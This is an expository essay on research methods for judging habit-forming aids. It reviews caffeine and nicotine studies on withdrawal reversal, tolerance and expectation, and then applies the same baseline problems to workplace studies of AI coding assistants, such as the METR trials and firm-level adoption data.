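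The table gives results for the 34 students whose saliva samples suggested that they had followed the instructions, 17 in each group.

| Test and group | Before the drink | Change after placebo | Change after caffeine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time (ms), three weeks off caffeine | 402 | −1 | +3 |
| Reaction time (ms), one night off | 460 | +47 | −7 |
| Attention errors, three weeks off | 19.3 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
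| Attention errors, one night off | 32.3 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Reasoning problems solved, three weeks off | 69.0 | +8.7 | +2.3 |
| Reasoning problems solved, one night off | 54.3 | +0.7 | +4.8 |

Caffeine made the students who were one night off it 54 milliseconds faster and reduced their errors by nearly ten. The same dose made almost no difference to the speed or errors of the students who were three weeks off. Researchers running an ordinary trial would have tested only the first group and might have concluded that caffeine sharpens attention.

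The results do not fit the hypothesis perfectly. Caffeine should have raised the overnight abstainers to the level of the others, but it mainly kept them from getting worse. Their reaction time after caffeine was about 453 milliseconds, compared with about 401 for the long-term abstainers after placebo. This difference could mean that the habit made the students slower even when they had their caffeine. It could also mean that one small dose does not undo a night of withdrawal, or that the groups, with only 17 students each, differed from the start. Before the drink, the gap in reaction time was not statistically significant, although the gaps in attention errors and reasoning were. Rogers and colleagues point to two experiments from 1998, one on recognizing letters and one on reaction time, that matched the predictions more closely.

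*Dietary caffeine, performance and mood* (2005) used a larger sample of 96 people, who alternated weekly between caffeine and placebo for four weeks. They took each three times a day, and the caffeine came to about 370 milligrams a day for someone weighing 70 kilograms. Caffeine had no significant net effect on performance or mood in rested participants, and it did not restore what others had lost through lack of sleep. A week on placebo is long enough for most people's withdrawal to pass, but symptoms can last nine days, so a few participants may not have recovered fully.

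Lin, Weibel and colleagues (2023), in *Brain activity during a working memory task after daily caffeine intake*, tested the same people on daily caffeine, on placebo and in caffeine withdrawal. Twenty young men who normally consumed about 470 milligrams of caffeine a day went through three ten-day conditions in random order. In one they took caffeine capsules three times a day, and in another identical placebo capsules. In the third they took caffeine until the morning of the ninth day and then switched to placebo, so they were close to the peak of withdrawal on the tenth day. Neither the men nor the staff who tested them knew which condition they were in.

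On the tenth day, the men did two versions of a task in which letters appeared one after another. In the easy version, which mostly requires attention, they only had to spot the letter K. Their average reaction time was 532 milliseconds on placebo, 536 on caffeine and 560 in withdrawal. As withdrawal reversal predicts, they were about as fast on caffeine as after ten days without it, and they slowed down when the caffeine stopped. Comparing caffeine with withdrawal alone would have shown a benefit of 24 milliseconds, even though caffeine gave no net benefit over placebo.

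In the hard version, participants had to judge whether each letter matched the one three places earlier. This tests working memory, the ability to hold and update information for a few seconds. After adjusting for performance on the easy version, Lin and colleagues found that participants made more errors on caffeine (d = 0.40) and in withdrawal (d = 0.45) than on placebo. The median was five errors per 100 correct answers on placebo and seven in each of the other conditions. Comparing only caffeine with withdrawal would have shown no difference and missed that both were worse than placebo. In the clerk's terms, the on–off gap was about zero and the net benefit was negative. However, the study was small, included only men, and used pure caffeine, so the result needs repeating before anyone concludes that coffee impairs working memory.

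Recordings of the brain's electrical activity provide some further support. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 3*, a review of such studies, describes a controlled comparison of long-term caffeine use, a single dose and abstinence. Withdrawal increased slow theta waves, and long-term use had relatively few lasting benefits.

Based on the long-term withdrawal studies, the best explanation for regular users' gains in attention and reaction speed is that caffeine reverses withdrawal. Most of these studies are small, and although they found no significant net benefit, there could still be a small one. But the studies that found evidence against this explanation tested non-consumers or gave participants caffeine before the test dose, and none included a group of regular users who had recovered from withdrawal.

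A former coffee drinker may differ from someone who never drank coffee, and even long-term withdrawal experiments can miss a permanent effect of the habit because people would still show it after three weeks without caffeine. Lin and colleagues suggest that the effects they observed may disappear within ten days of abstinence, so this is probably a minor concern with caffeine. It would matter more for a habit that can erode skills, as AI use might.

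### How quickly the benefit shrinks

Rogers's reply about non-consumers assumes that people who initially benefit from caffeine later become tolerant to it. Beaumont, Cordery and colleagues tested this assumption on endurance cycling in *Chronic ingestion of a low-dose of caffeine induces tolerance*. They recruited 18 active men who consumed less than 75 milligrams of caffeine a day, about one cup of instant coffee. Each man cycled for an hour at a fixed intensity and then did as much work as he could in 30 minutes, once after a placebo and once after 3 milligrams of caffeine per kilogram of body weight. The researchers then randomly assigned the men to 28 days of caffeine or placebo capsules and repeated the caffeine test on day 29.

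Before the 28 days, a dose of caffeine increased the work done in both groups, from 345 to 383 kilojoules in the group that would take caffeine daily and from 333 to 354 in the placebo group. After the 28 days, the daily caffeine group did only 358 kilojoules of work on the same dose, keeping about a third of its original gain. The placebo group did 352, keeping nearly all of its gain.

Tolerance is the natural explanation for the decline, though the tolerance may have been incomplete, since the daily users still did slightly better than in their original placebo test. However, the caffeine group began with a much larger gain than the placebo group, 38 kilojoules against 21, and by the end the gains were 13 and 19. If luck had inflated the first figure, some of the decline was a return to normal. The researchers also didn't repeat the placebo test after the 28 days, so the experiment couldn't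 show whether withdrawal had pushed the daily users' cycling without caffeine below its starting level.

*Time Course and Magnitude of Tolerance to the Ergogenic Effect of Caffeine* tracked the effect of caffeine over 20 days of daily doses. It measured the workload people could reach before their breathing rose disproportionately to their effort. Caffeine raised this workload for the first two weeks, after which the difference from placebo was no longer significant. However, the change in caffeine's effect over time was not significant either, which weakens the evidence for a decline.

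Both experiments concern exercise, and tolerance may develop at a different speed for mental tasks. The closest evidence comes from a study by Lin and colleagues. Participants reacted no faster in the easy task after nine days of caffeine than after nine days of placebo. The researchers interpret this as tolerance, but they did not test whether the first dose had helped.

### Baselines, compliance and separate results

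A comparison of caffeine with placebo can measure a net benefit only if the people on placebo have recovered from withdrawal. Few studies meet this condition. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 1* reviewed 63 studies, six of which examined withdrawal reversal. Two of the six measured the effects of withdrawal or abstinence, two compared people with different caffeine habits, and two related brain responses to participants' usual or recent caffeine intake. In one withdrawal study it describes, the brain's response to sounds weakened when heavy users abstained.

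Researchers can measure how long the abstinence must last. In *Habitual coffee intake shapes the gut microbiome and modifies host physiology*, coffee drinkers gave up coffee for 14 days and reported their symptoms on days 2, 4 and 14. Headache, drowsiness and other symptoms had dropped markedly by day 4, but cravings barely changed over the two weeks. Researchers who waited for people to stop wanting coffee might therefore wait much longer than performance takes to recover.

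The same study shows why the comparison group should take the tests as often as the coffee drinkers. After two weeks without coffee, the drinkers improved on a test of rapid mental addition. They might have been recovering from an effect of coffee, or they might have done better because they had taken the test before. The non-drinkers took it only once, so their results cannot show how much practice alone would have helped. The study mainly examined gut bacteria, and University College Cork's *New research reveals mechanisms behind coffee’s positive effects on the gut-brain axis* (2026) discloses that a coffee-industry body, the Institute for Scientific Information on Coffee, sponsored it.

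Researchers also need to check that people really abstain. Rogers and colleagues found too much caffeine in the saliva of 14 of their 48 students, including 6 of the 23 who should have had none for three weeks. They excluded all 14, and report that keeping them would have made the effects of both caffeine and withdrawal look smaller. The groups become more alike when some abstainers secretly keep using caffeine. The researchers took saliva only on the two test days, so someone who drank ordinary coffee in the second week would still have passed. Lin and colleagues tested their participants' sweat for caffeine every evening and excluded one man's results from the caffeine condition. Pitsikas and colleagues relied on what people told them, and did not ask about tea or energy drinks.

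Caffeine's effects differ so much between abilities that a single overall score would be misleading. In the experiment by Rogers and colleagues, caffeine made students tap two keys faster, by about 1.4 seconds over 300 taps, whether they had been off caffeine for one night or three weeks. Relief of withdrawal cannot explain this pattern, so caffeine seems to increase tapping speed directly. Rogers later argued that faster responses in other studies may also reflect physical performance rather than alertness. The same dose tended to make the students' hands less steady and had no detectable effect on their memory for words.

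Working memory appears to follow a different pattern. In Pitsikas and colleagues' experiment, moving from an easy to a hard letter-matching task slowed regular drinkers by 332 milliseconds after coffee and 272 without it. Lin and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for the easy task, daily caffeine slowed responses on their hard task compared with both placebo and withdrawal. They suggest that two kinds of adenosine receptor may be responsible. A1 receptors adapt to daily caffeine, which would produce tolerance and withdrawal in attention. A2A receptors adapt much less, so caffeine may keep disturbing working memory for as long as people take it. If caffeine sped up responses on one task and slowed them on the other, a score that averaged the two could show no effect.

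## Nicotine experiments on enhancement, withdrawal and expectation

Nicotine produces a modest gain in attention even in people who have no withdrawal to relieve, whereas most of caffeine's apparent gain disappeared once regular users had recovered from withdrawal. Smokers often say that a cigarette helps them concentrate, and many experiments in the 1970s and 1980s seemed to confirm it. *Meta-analysis of the acute effects of nicotine and smoking on human performance* (Heishman, Kleykamp and Singleton, 2010) points out that most of these experiments tested smokers who had gone without tobacco for some time, so they showed only that smoking reverses the effects of withdrawal.

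### Gains without withdrawal

Heishman and colleagues pooled 41 double-blind studies that compared nicotine with a placebo. They accepted only studies of non-smokers and of smokers who had gone without tobacco for two hours or less. This ruled out much of the research, because 40% of the 256 relevant articles they found had tested people after more than four hours without tobacco.

The table shows average effects in Hedges's g, a version of Cohen's d corrected for small samples. Positive numbers mean people did better on nicotine, which for speed means they responded faster. An effect is not statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, includes zero.

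| Ability | Effect of nicotine (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine motor skill, such as finger tapping | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
| Staying alert: accuracy | 0.34 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Staying alert: speed | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.52 |
| Directing attention: accuracy | 0.13 | −0.41 to 0.67 |
| Directing attention: speed | 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.44 |
| Recall within three minutes: accuracy | 0.44 | 0.17 to 0.71 |
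| Recall after ten minutes or more: accuracy | 0.17 | −0.13 to 0.47 |
| Working memory: accuracy | −0.11 | −0.46 to 0.24 |
| Working memory: speed | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.53 |

Six of the nine effects are significant. Relief of withdrawal cannot explain the gains of non-smokers, who took part in 29 of the 48 experiments in these studies. Whether it could explain the gains of smokers in the other 19 depends on how soon withdrawal begins. According to the review *Chronic Cigarette Smoking*, withdrawal usually doesn't affect performance until 8 to 12 hours after the last dose, probably because smokers keep a fairly high level of nicotine in their blood during the day. Heishman and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers have found deficits within 30 minutes to two hours. Withdrawal that early could have affected the 13 experiments in which smokers went without tobacco for an hour or two, but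 not the six in which they didn't have to abstain.

If the smokers' gains came partly from relief from withdrawal, they should be larger than the non-smokers' gains. Heishman and colleagues could compare the two groups on four of the six measures that nicotine significantly improved. Smokers gained more on three and less on the fourth, response speed in alertness tasks, but none of the differences was significant. Relief may therefore explain a little of the smokers' gains, but it can't explain most of them.

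The gain in working memory is less convincing than the others. In two experiments where non-smokers recalled digits, nicotine made them much faster (g of 0.88 and 1.05) but much less accurate (−0.72 and −1.07). They may have traded accuracy for speed. This can't explain the results for staying alert, where both speed and accuracy improved.

The averages may also be somewhat too high. When a study tested several doses, Heishman and colleagues used the one with the largest effect, whether good or bad. They also had to leave out results without usable statistics, which researchers are more likely to omit when they find no effect. For one kind of memory test, they dropped three of the five results because the papers said that nicotine had no effect but gave no numbers. They did not search for unpublished studies.

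### Later trials and industry funding

Later reviews report less consistent results. Novak and Wang (2024), in *The effect of e-cigarettes on cognitive function*, write that research on single doses of nicotine has found both improvement and impairment. *Insights into Pharmacological Activities of Nicotine and 6-Hydroxy-L-nicotine, a Bacterial Nicotine Derivative* calls the results contradictory and cites an experiment in which smoking did not improve the cognition of 22 occasional smokers. But small experiments often miss real effects. Heishman and colleagues calculate that a study with 20 people has a 56% chance of detecting a medium effect and a 14% chance of detecting a small one.

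A 2020 systematic review covered 32 randomized trials published between 2009 and 2016, again limited to non-smokers and smokers who had abstained for at most two hours. It sorted the trials by their authors' conclusions. Of the 22 trials that tested attention, nine reported a benefit, nine had mixed results, four found no effect and none found overall harm. The reviewers concluded that nicotine has no consistent effect on cognition. However, we would expect roughly this mixture from mostly small trials if nicotine improves attention by about 0.3 standard deviations. We might also see it if nicotine did nothing and researchers tended not to publish disappointing results, and the reviewers did find signs of this publication bias.

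The review's second aim was to find out whether funding predicts findings. In a 1997 analysis of 91 studies, the 35 that acknowledged tobacco industry support were significantly more likely to reach conclusions favorable to the industry. For the newer trials, the reviewers checked the authors' disclosures and searched for their names in internal tobacco company lists of funded researchers. Eleven of the 141 authors were on the lists. They had worked on 11 of the 32 trials, and none had disclosed the earlier funding in those papers.

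Nineteen trials had some link to the tobacco or drug industry. Their odds of reporting a benefit were 0.8 times those of trials without a link, so they were, if anything, slightly less favorable. But the confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 5.26, so an industry link could still have raised the odds of a favorable result about fivefold.

The reviewers also counted a trial as linked if any author had ever worked for either industry or received money from it, even though some of that money had paid for unrelated research up to two decades earlier. The 1997 analysis counted only sponsorship that the studies acknowledged, which is more likely to influence a result, so both analyses could be right. Only five trials had government funding, declared no conflicts of interest and had no known industry link. Three of them reported a benefit and two had mixed results, which suggests that industry money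 did not create the whole effect, though five trials are weak evidence.

### From one dose to years of use

Nicotine could sharpen attention without making smokers think better than they would have if they had never smoked. In the notation used for the insurance clerk, an experiment that gives non-smokers nicotine measures Y(N,1) − Y(N,0), while the net benefit is Y(H,1) − Y(N,0). The two differ by Y(H,1) − Y(N,1), the effect of years of use on performance with the drug.

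Experiments on smokers who have just smoked show the effect of adding more nicotine, so they don't measure the net benefit either.

Long-term evidence, however, links smoking to worse cognition. Heishman and colleagues cite reviews in which smokers had a higher risk of dementia and faster cognitive decline with age than people who had never smoked. In middle age, smoking is associated with slower visual search and poorer memory for words. Smoking may therefore improve performance slightly with each dose and still impair it over time. But these studies compare people who chose to smoke with people who didn't, and the likely causes, such as damage to blood vessels, may have more to do with smoke than with nicotine.

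Vaping exposes people to nicotine without smoke, but they still choose whether to vape. Tobacco in Australia's *Cognitive effects* reports that e-cigarette users are more likely than non-users to have trouble concentrating and remembering. Nicotine may have caused this, or people who already struggle to concentrate may be more inclined to vape. No ethics committee would let researchers test this by assigning non-smokers to years of nicotine, but researchers can follow people who stop.

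### The time course after quitting

A graph of invented data shows scores on an attention test by days since the last cigarette. A horizontal line at 70 marks the average score of similar people who have never smoked.

If nicotine directly helps a smoker and she has no withdrawal, she might score 74 while she smokes, then drop to 70 when she quits and stay there. This single step down to the line is an offset effect.

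If nicotine only relieves withdrawal, a smoker who scores 70 while smoking shows a temporary withdrawal effect after quitting. Her score falls to perhaps 64 in the first few days and returns to 70 over the following weeks.

A smoker who experiences both enhancement and withdrawal might start at 74, fall to 64 after quitting and recover to 70. A researcher whose only baseline was her score before quitting might conclude from her failure to return to 74 that smoking had done lasting damage. In fact, she would have lost only the drug's direct help. Either lasting damage or a weakness that she had before she ever smoked would leave her below 70.

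Researchers therefore need to test people several times after they quit and compare them with people who never smoked. In 2001, Ward and colleagues followed 46 quitters and 29 non-smokers for 28 days. That is long enough to track a dip that recovers within two weeks, but a deficit that took two months to fade would still look permanent on the last day.

It is unclear whether attention recovers within a month of quitting smoking. *Patterns of change in withdrawal symptoms, desire to smoke, reward motivation* (Dawkins, Powell and colleagues, 2009) describes two studies that seem to conflict. Shiffman and colleagues found that quitters' mental arithmetic scores returned to their earlier level within ten days. Gilbert and colleagues found that quitters became less accurate on a test of rapid visual attention, and after 31 days they still scored below their own earlier level and below people who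 continued to smoke.

Both results could be correct, because the tests measure different things. Heishman and colleagues found that nicotine directly improves accuracy on tests of alertness, including the one Gilbert and colleagues used. People who quit should lose that benefit permanently, so an offset effect would produce a lasting drop relative to smokers. Slow withdrawal or lasting harm could also produce that drop, and comparing quitters with smokers can't show which explanation is right. Quitters' arithmetic may have recovered quickly because nicotine gives little direct help with it, or because practice made up for what they lost.

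In a longer study, Dawkins and colleagues tested 145 smokers after a night without tobacco, then randomly assigned 107 to quit without medication and 38 to continue smoking. They repeated the tests after a week, a month and three months. The continuing smokers had a cigarette just before each follow-up. The analysis covers the 33 quitters who went three months without smoking and the 31 continuing smokers who came to every session.

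The quitters' withdrawal symptoms, anxiety and low mood eased over the first month. By then the quitters felt no worse than smokers who had just had a cigarette, and they had much less desire to smoke. This looks like withdrawal followed by recovery, but the study didn't include people who had never smoked, so we can't tell whether either group felt as well as they do.

Results differed on one test of self-control, in which participants had to look away from an object that suddenly appeared at the edge of their vision. After three months, the continuing smokers were significantly more accurate than they had been after their night without tobacco, while the quitters had not improved. Dawkins and colleagues suggest that smokers have a lasting weakness, which smoking may have caused or which they may have had before they started. The result would fit equally well if nicotine helps people perform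 this task. Smokers who had just had a cigarette would then do better than they did without one, and quitters would stay at their unaided level, which may be normal. The evidence for any difference is also weak, because the two groups did not differ significantly at any single follow-up and a second test of self-control showed no change in either group.

More than two thirds of the people assigned to quit had relapsed or dropped out by the end. If those with the worst withdrawal were the first to go back to smoking, the results from the 33 who remained would understate how hard quitting is. Any study in which people are asked to give up a habit has this problem, however carefully they are assigned.

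### The drug, the ritual and what people believe

A smoker who quits loses both nicotine and the ritual of lighting and puffing a cigarette. She also knows she has quit, and she may believe she will be too irritable to get through the day. Any of these could make her feel worse.

In *Pharmacological, sensorimotor, and expectancy effects on tobacco withdrawal*, Guillot, Stone and colleagues (2015) varied nicotine, the ritual of smoking and people's expectations in the same experiment. They recruited 32 people who smoked 10 to 30 cigarettes a day and told them not to smoke after 9 p.m. The next morning, everyone put on a skin patch. Half of the patches contained 21 milligrams of nicotine and half were placebos. Independently of this, the researchers told half of the participants that their patch contained nicotine and the other half that it didn't. Finally, half smoked cigarettes with almost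 no nicotine, to reproduce the ritual without the drug, and half smoked nothing. The researchers described these cigarettes as nicotine-free so that smoking them would not change what people believed about the drug.

This made eight combinations with four people in each. A mildly burning cream on the bandage over the patch kept people from noticing the tingle of nicotine. The deception worked well, since only four people doubted what they had been told, and two of them were wrong.

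Participants rated their mood, urge to smoke and withdrawal symptoms before putting on the patch and then every half hour for three and a half hours. Afterwards they could smoke their usual brand, but earned 20 cents for every five minutes they waited, up to 50 minutes. In the hour after that, each cigarette cost them 20 cents.

| What the researchers varied | Mood | Urge to smoke | Smoking when it cost money |
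|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine or placebo in the patch | Nicotine kept up good mood and interest in pleasant things | Fell more slowly with nicotine | No significant effect |
| Told nicotine or told placebo | Bad mood eased faster in those told nicotine | No significant effect | Those told nicotine waited longer (d = 0.72) |
| Low-nicotine cigarettes or none | Less bad mood with the cigarettes | Lower, and fell further, with the cigarettes | Waited longer (d = 0.70) and smoked less (d = 1.0) with the cigarettes |

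Nicotine mainly preserved pleasure, while the smoking ritual reduced the urge to smoke the most. People's beliefs about the patch affected their bad mood and how long they held out, but not their overall withdrawal symptom score. Only the ritual changed that score, though the group with cigarettes already had somewhat milder symptoms before the experiment began.

The effects of belief are the least certain of these results. Guillot and colleagues ran about 60 statistical tests without correcting for their number, so chance alone would produce about three significant results. They found 15, but only two of those were among the 20 tests of belief, and chance alone would produce one. With four people in each combination, they also couldn't examine whether belief matters more when the drug is absent.

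Belief alone could nonetheless produce symptoms. A smoker who thinks her patch is empty expects a bad morning, which may make her tense and alert to signs of withdrawal. She then notices a restlessness she would have ignored on another day, blames the missing nicotine and worries more about the next few hours. All of this can happen without any change in the nicotine in her blood. Doctors call harm that comes from expecting harm a nocebo effect, the opposite of a placebo effect.

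Ordinary placebo trials often fail to rule out the effects of expectation. Guillot and colleagues note that people in nicotine patch trials correctly guess which patch they have more often than chance would predict. Those who realize they have the placebo may feel worse because they know it, and researchers will then attribute the difference to nicotine. Trials of AI assistants are more exposed to this problem because participants know whether they are using one.

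Expectations may affect how people say they feel more than how well they perform. *Effects of Nicotine Pharmacology and Stimulus Expectancies on Withdrawal and Attentional Processing* describes an experiment that varied both the nicotine dose in a cigarette and the dose smokers were told to expect. The higher dose made them faster on a test of sustained attention, but the real dose had no detectable effect on the withdrawal symptoms they reported. The dose they were told to expect changed their reported symptoms but had no detectable effect on their attention. Oddly, smokers who expected the low dose reported fewer symptoms, perhaps because those expecting a strong cigarette were disappointed when they didn't feel much better. If the researchers had only asked the smokers how they felt, they would have missed the drug's effect on attention.

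## Workplace productivity studies and the baselines they use

Researchers who study AI at work usually don't control participants' earlier use of it, so a person working "without AI" may never have used it or may have used it until that morning. Nicotine researchers, by contrast, can decide how long participants go without a cigarette before a test. Most of the workplace AI studies concern programmers, whose tools record much of what they do.

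The studies make three kinds of comparison. The table uses the notation from the insurance clerk's example, with H for habitual users and N for never-users.

| Comparison | What it measures | How dependence affects it |
|---|---|---|
| New users against non-users | Y(N,1) − Y(N,0) | Not at all, but it ends before a habit can do harm |
| Habitual users with AI on and off | Y(H,1) − Y(H,0) | Overstates the net benefit if the habit has weakened unaided work, and understates it if using AI has taught people something |
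| Users against their own output before they adopted AI | Y(H,1) − earlier Y(N,0) | Little, but anything else that changed in the meantime can distort it |

### New users against non-users

The earliest trials had the cleanest baseline. They tested GitHub Copilot, which at first only suggested code as a programmer typed. It became generally available in June 2022, so few people in the control groups could have formed a habit of using it. In an experiment by Peng and colleagues, developers with Copilot wrote a simple web server 55.8% faster than those without it, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study that summarizes the early trials. Cui and colleagues then ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and found an average gain of 26%. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026)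 reports that access to Copilot raised weekly pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to check and merge) by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

Dependence can't have inflated these gains, because the people without Copilot had hardly ever used it. But the people with Copilot were new to it, so their gain may differ from the net benefit after a year of use. This matters most for junior developers, who gained the most in Cui and colleagues' trials and have the most left to learn.

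Researchers would struggle to repeat these trials today. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which over 70% of developers reported using AI daily by 2026. A control group would consist mostly of people who had just given up AI for the study, plus a few who had chosen never to use it and may be unusual in other ways.

### Habitual users switched on and off

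*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial METR ran in early 2025 that randomized AI access by task. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

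Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%. Screen recordings showed that with AI the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it and doing nothing visible.

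These developers were somewhere between people who had never used AI and habitual users. Nearly all had used language models before, most for tens to hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor. Any dependence would have slowed them when they worked without AI, which would have made AI look better than it was, so dependence can't explain the slowdown. If they were at all dependent, AI slowed them by more than 19% compared with how fast they would have been without the habit.

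Becker and colleagues consider whether practice with Cursor helps. The one developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of experience with it was roughly 25% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues warn that unaided skills may atrophy as people spend more time with AI, in which case a speedup might come mostly from weaker work without it. A second developer later reported having had over 100 hours of experience before the trial, and including that person reduces the speedup to about zero.

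Tasks in the trial took two hours on average, and each developer did some with AI and some without. If giving up AI causes a withdrawal effect, this schedule left no time for it to fade. But doing almost half of the tasks without AI kept the developers in practice.

The 19% figure is out of date because much better tools have replaced the ones studied. The developers' misjudgment of their own speed is still relevant, because many later claims about AI's benefits are based on what habitual users believe.

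### When developers won't work without AI

METR began its second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

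METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the condition without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

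*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated that AI sped up tasks by 6% overall but by 12% when developers had predicted that it would save substantial time. If the tasks that developers held back from the experiment were mostly of this kind, the 6% average was too low.

METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on how much AI speeds these developers up. That is reasonable for the gap between their speed with and without AI, but the net benefit could still be lower than the estimate.

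Suppose six developers, none of them dependent on AI, agree to join a trial, and AI cuts their task times by 5%. Four others refuse, and AI would cut their times by 40%. The trial reports a 5% saving, but the average saving for all ten, compared with how they now work without AI, is 19%. The four who refused may save so much partly because they have become slow without AI. If AI would save them only 20% compared with how they would work had they never formed the habit, the average net benefit for all ten is 11%. If it would save them nothing on that comparison, the average is 3%, and the trial has overstated the net benefit even though it left out the people most eager to use AI.

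METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers expecting more from AI, which is plausible because the tools improved so much during 2025. But a developer who expects a task to take 20 hours by hand may be right partly because they are out of practice. The shift from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup is just as ambiguous, even apart from the missing tasks. Better models, more skill in using them and slower work without them would all increase the measured speedup.

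METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was asked. METR expected the speed figure to be higher because people also use AI for tasks that would not have been worth doing without it. METR's own employees, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value.

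In one question, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, a team would need to hire to replace them. The copies have the respondent's present skills, including any that have faded, so even an accurate answer would measure the on–off gap, the difference between the respondent's current output with and without AI. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the value of faster work. The figure would also include any dread of working without AI, regardless of how productive the respondent would be that month.

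*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. In the second round, those whose main concern was dependency on the tool reported the highest productivity gains. The developers whom AI helps most may also use it most, and so worry most about dependency. Alternatively, their unaided work may have declined, which would make the tool's contribution look larger to them.

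### Before and after adoption in firms

Firms can avoid refusals by comparing people's work with their own earlier work, so that nobody has to stop using AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within 12 months. He and colleagues obtained the company's records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly reached its target after ten months.

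AI adoption explains only part of the doubling in output. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at April 2026 levels of use. Two stricter methods, which compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

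Studies need to compare AI users with colleagues who don't use AI because output can rise without it. *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of developers' activity logs, found that developers typed more over time whether or not they used AI. In a before-and-after comparison of AI users alone, the whole increase would have looked like an effect of AI.

He and colleagues' study compares developers' output with their own output before they began using AI habitually, so lost skill can't inflate the gain as it can in an on–off trial. But some developers may already have been using AI tools that the company's logs didn't record, which would make the gain look too small. The main estimate also counts later months in which adopters recorded no AI use as work without AI. If dependence makes developers slower in those months, the estimate will still somewhat overstate the gain.

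In other studies, the "before" period already includes years of AI use. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as the company introduced coding agents, which carry out longer tasks semi-autonomously. Engineers who adopted one merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. But they had already had access to Copilot in their code editors for several years, so the 24% is the gain from adding a newer assistant to an older one. The study did not measure how the engineers would perform with no assistant.

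Earlier AI use may also reduce the gain from a new tool. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) measured commits (recorded sets of changes) in open-source projects that began accepting code from agents. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI use, agents raised monthly commits by 36%. In 117 projects whose developers already used AI-equipped editors, the average gain was 3%, and after six months commits were about 35% below the level expected without agents.

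When people already use an AI assistant, a small effect from a new one may only mean that the earlier assistant had already produced most of the gain. The projects with earlier AI use were also more popular and received more pull requests, so careful review may have slowed them down. The 24% gain at Microsoft shows that a new assistant can still add a substantial benefit after long access to an older one.

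### Code written and software released

A study can have a sound baseline and still exaggerate the benefit by measuring the wrong outcome. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how AI tools affected each stage of software production, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The table shows the percentage increases 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted each kind of tool.

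| Output | Autocomplete | Agents the developer supervises | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

A release is a version of the software that people can install and use. Each row adds up to one of the study's headline figures: AI raised commits by about 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

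The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year might be using AI without leaving a public trace. They compared people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 with developers from 2021, before these tools were on the market. They compared people who adopted agents in 2025 with developers from 2024, when many programmers already used chatbots or autocomplete, so the gains measured for agents are partly gains over older AI tools.

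Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking percentages with a model in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before it with effort at that stage. More code is of limited use if nobody has more time to review it. If the amount of incoming work grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, their estimates imply that the stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3),

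where θ is the percentage by which output would rise if incoming work rose by 1%. Take a θ of 0.5. Twice as much code then raises output at the next stage by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

He and colleagues' study of one company shows how such a bottleneck can arise. Pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, so there is no clear sign that quality suffered. But a count of merged pull requests would not have shown the shift from human to automated review.

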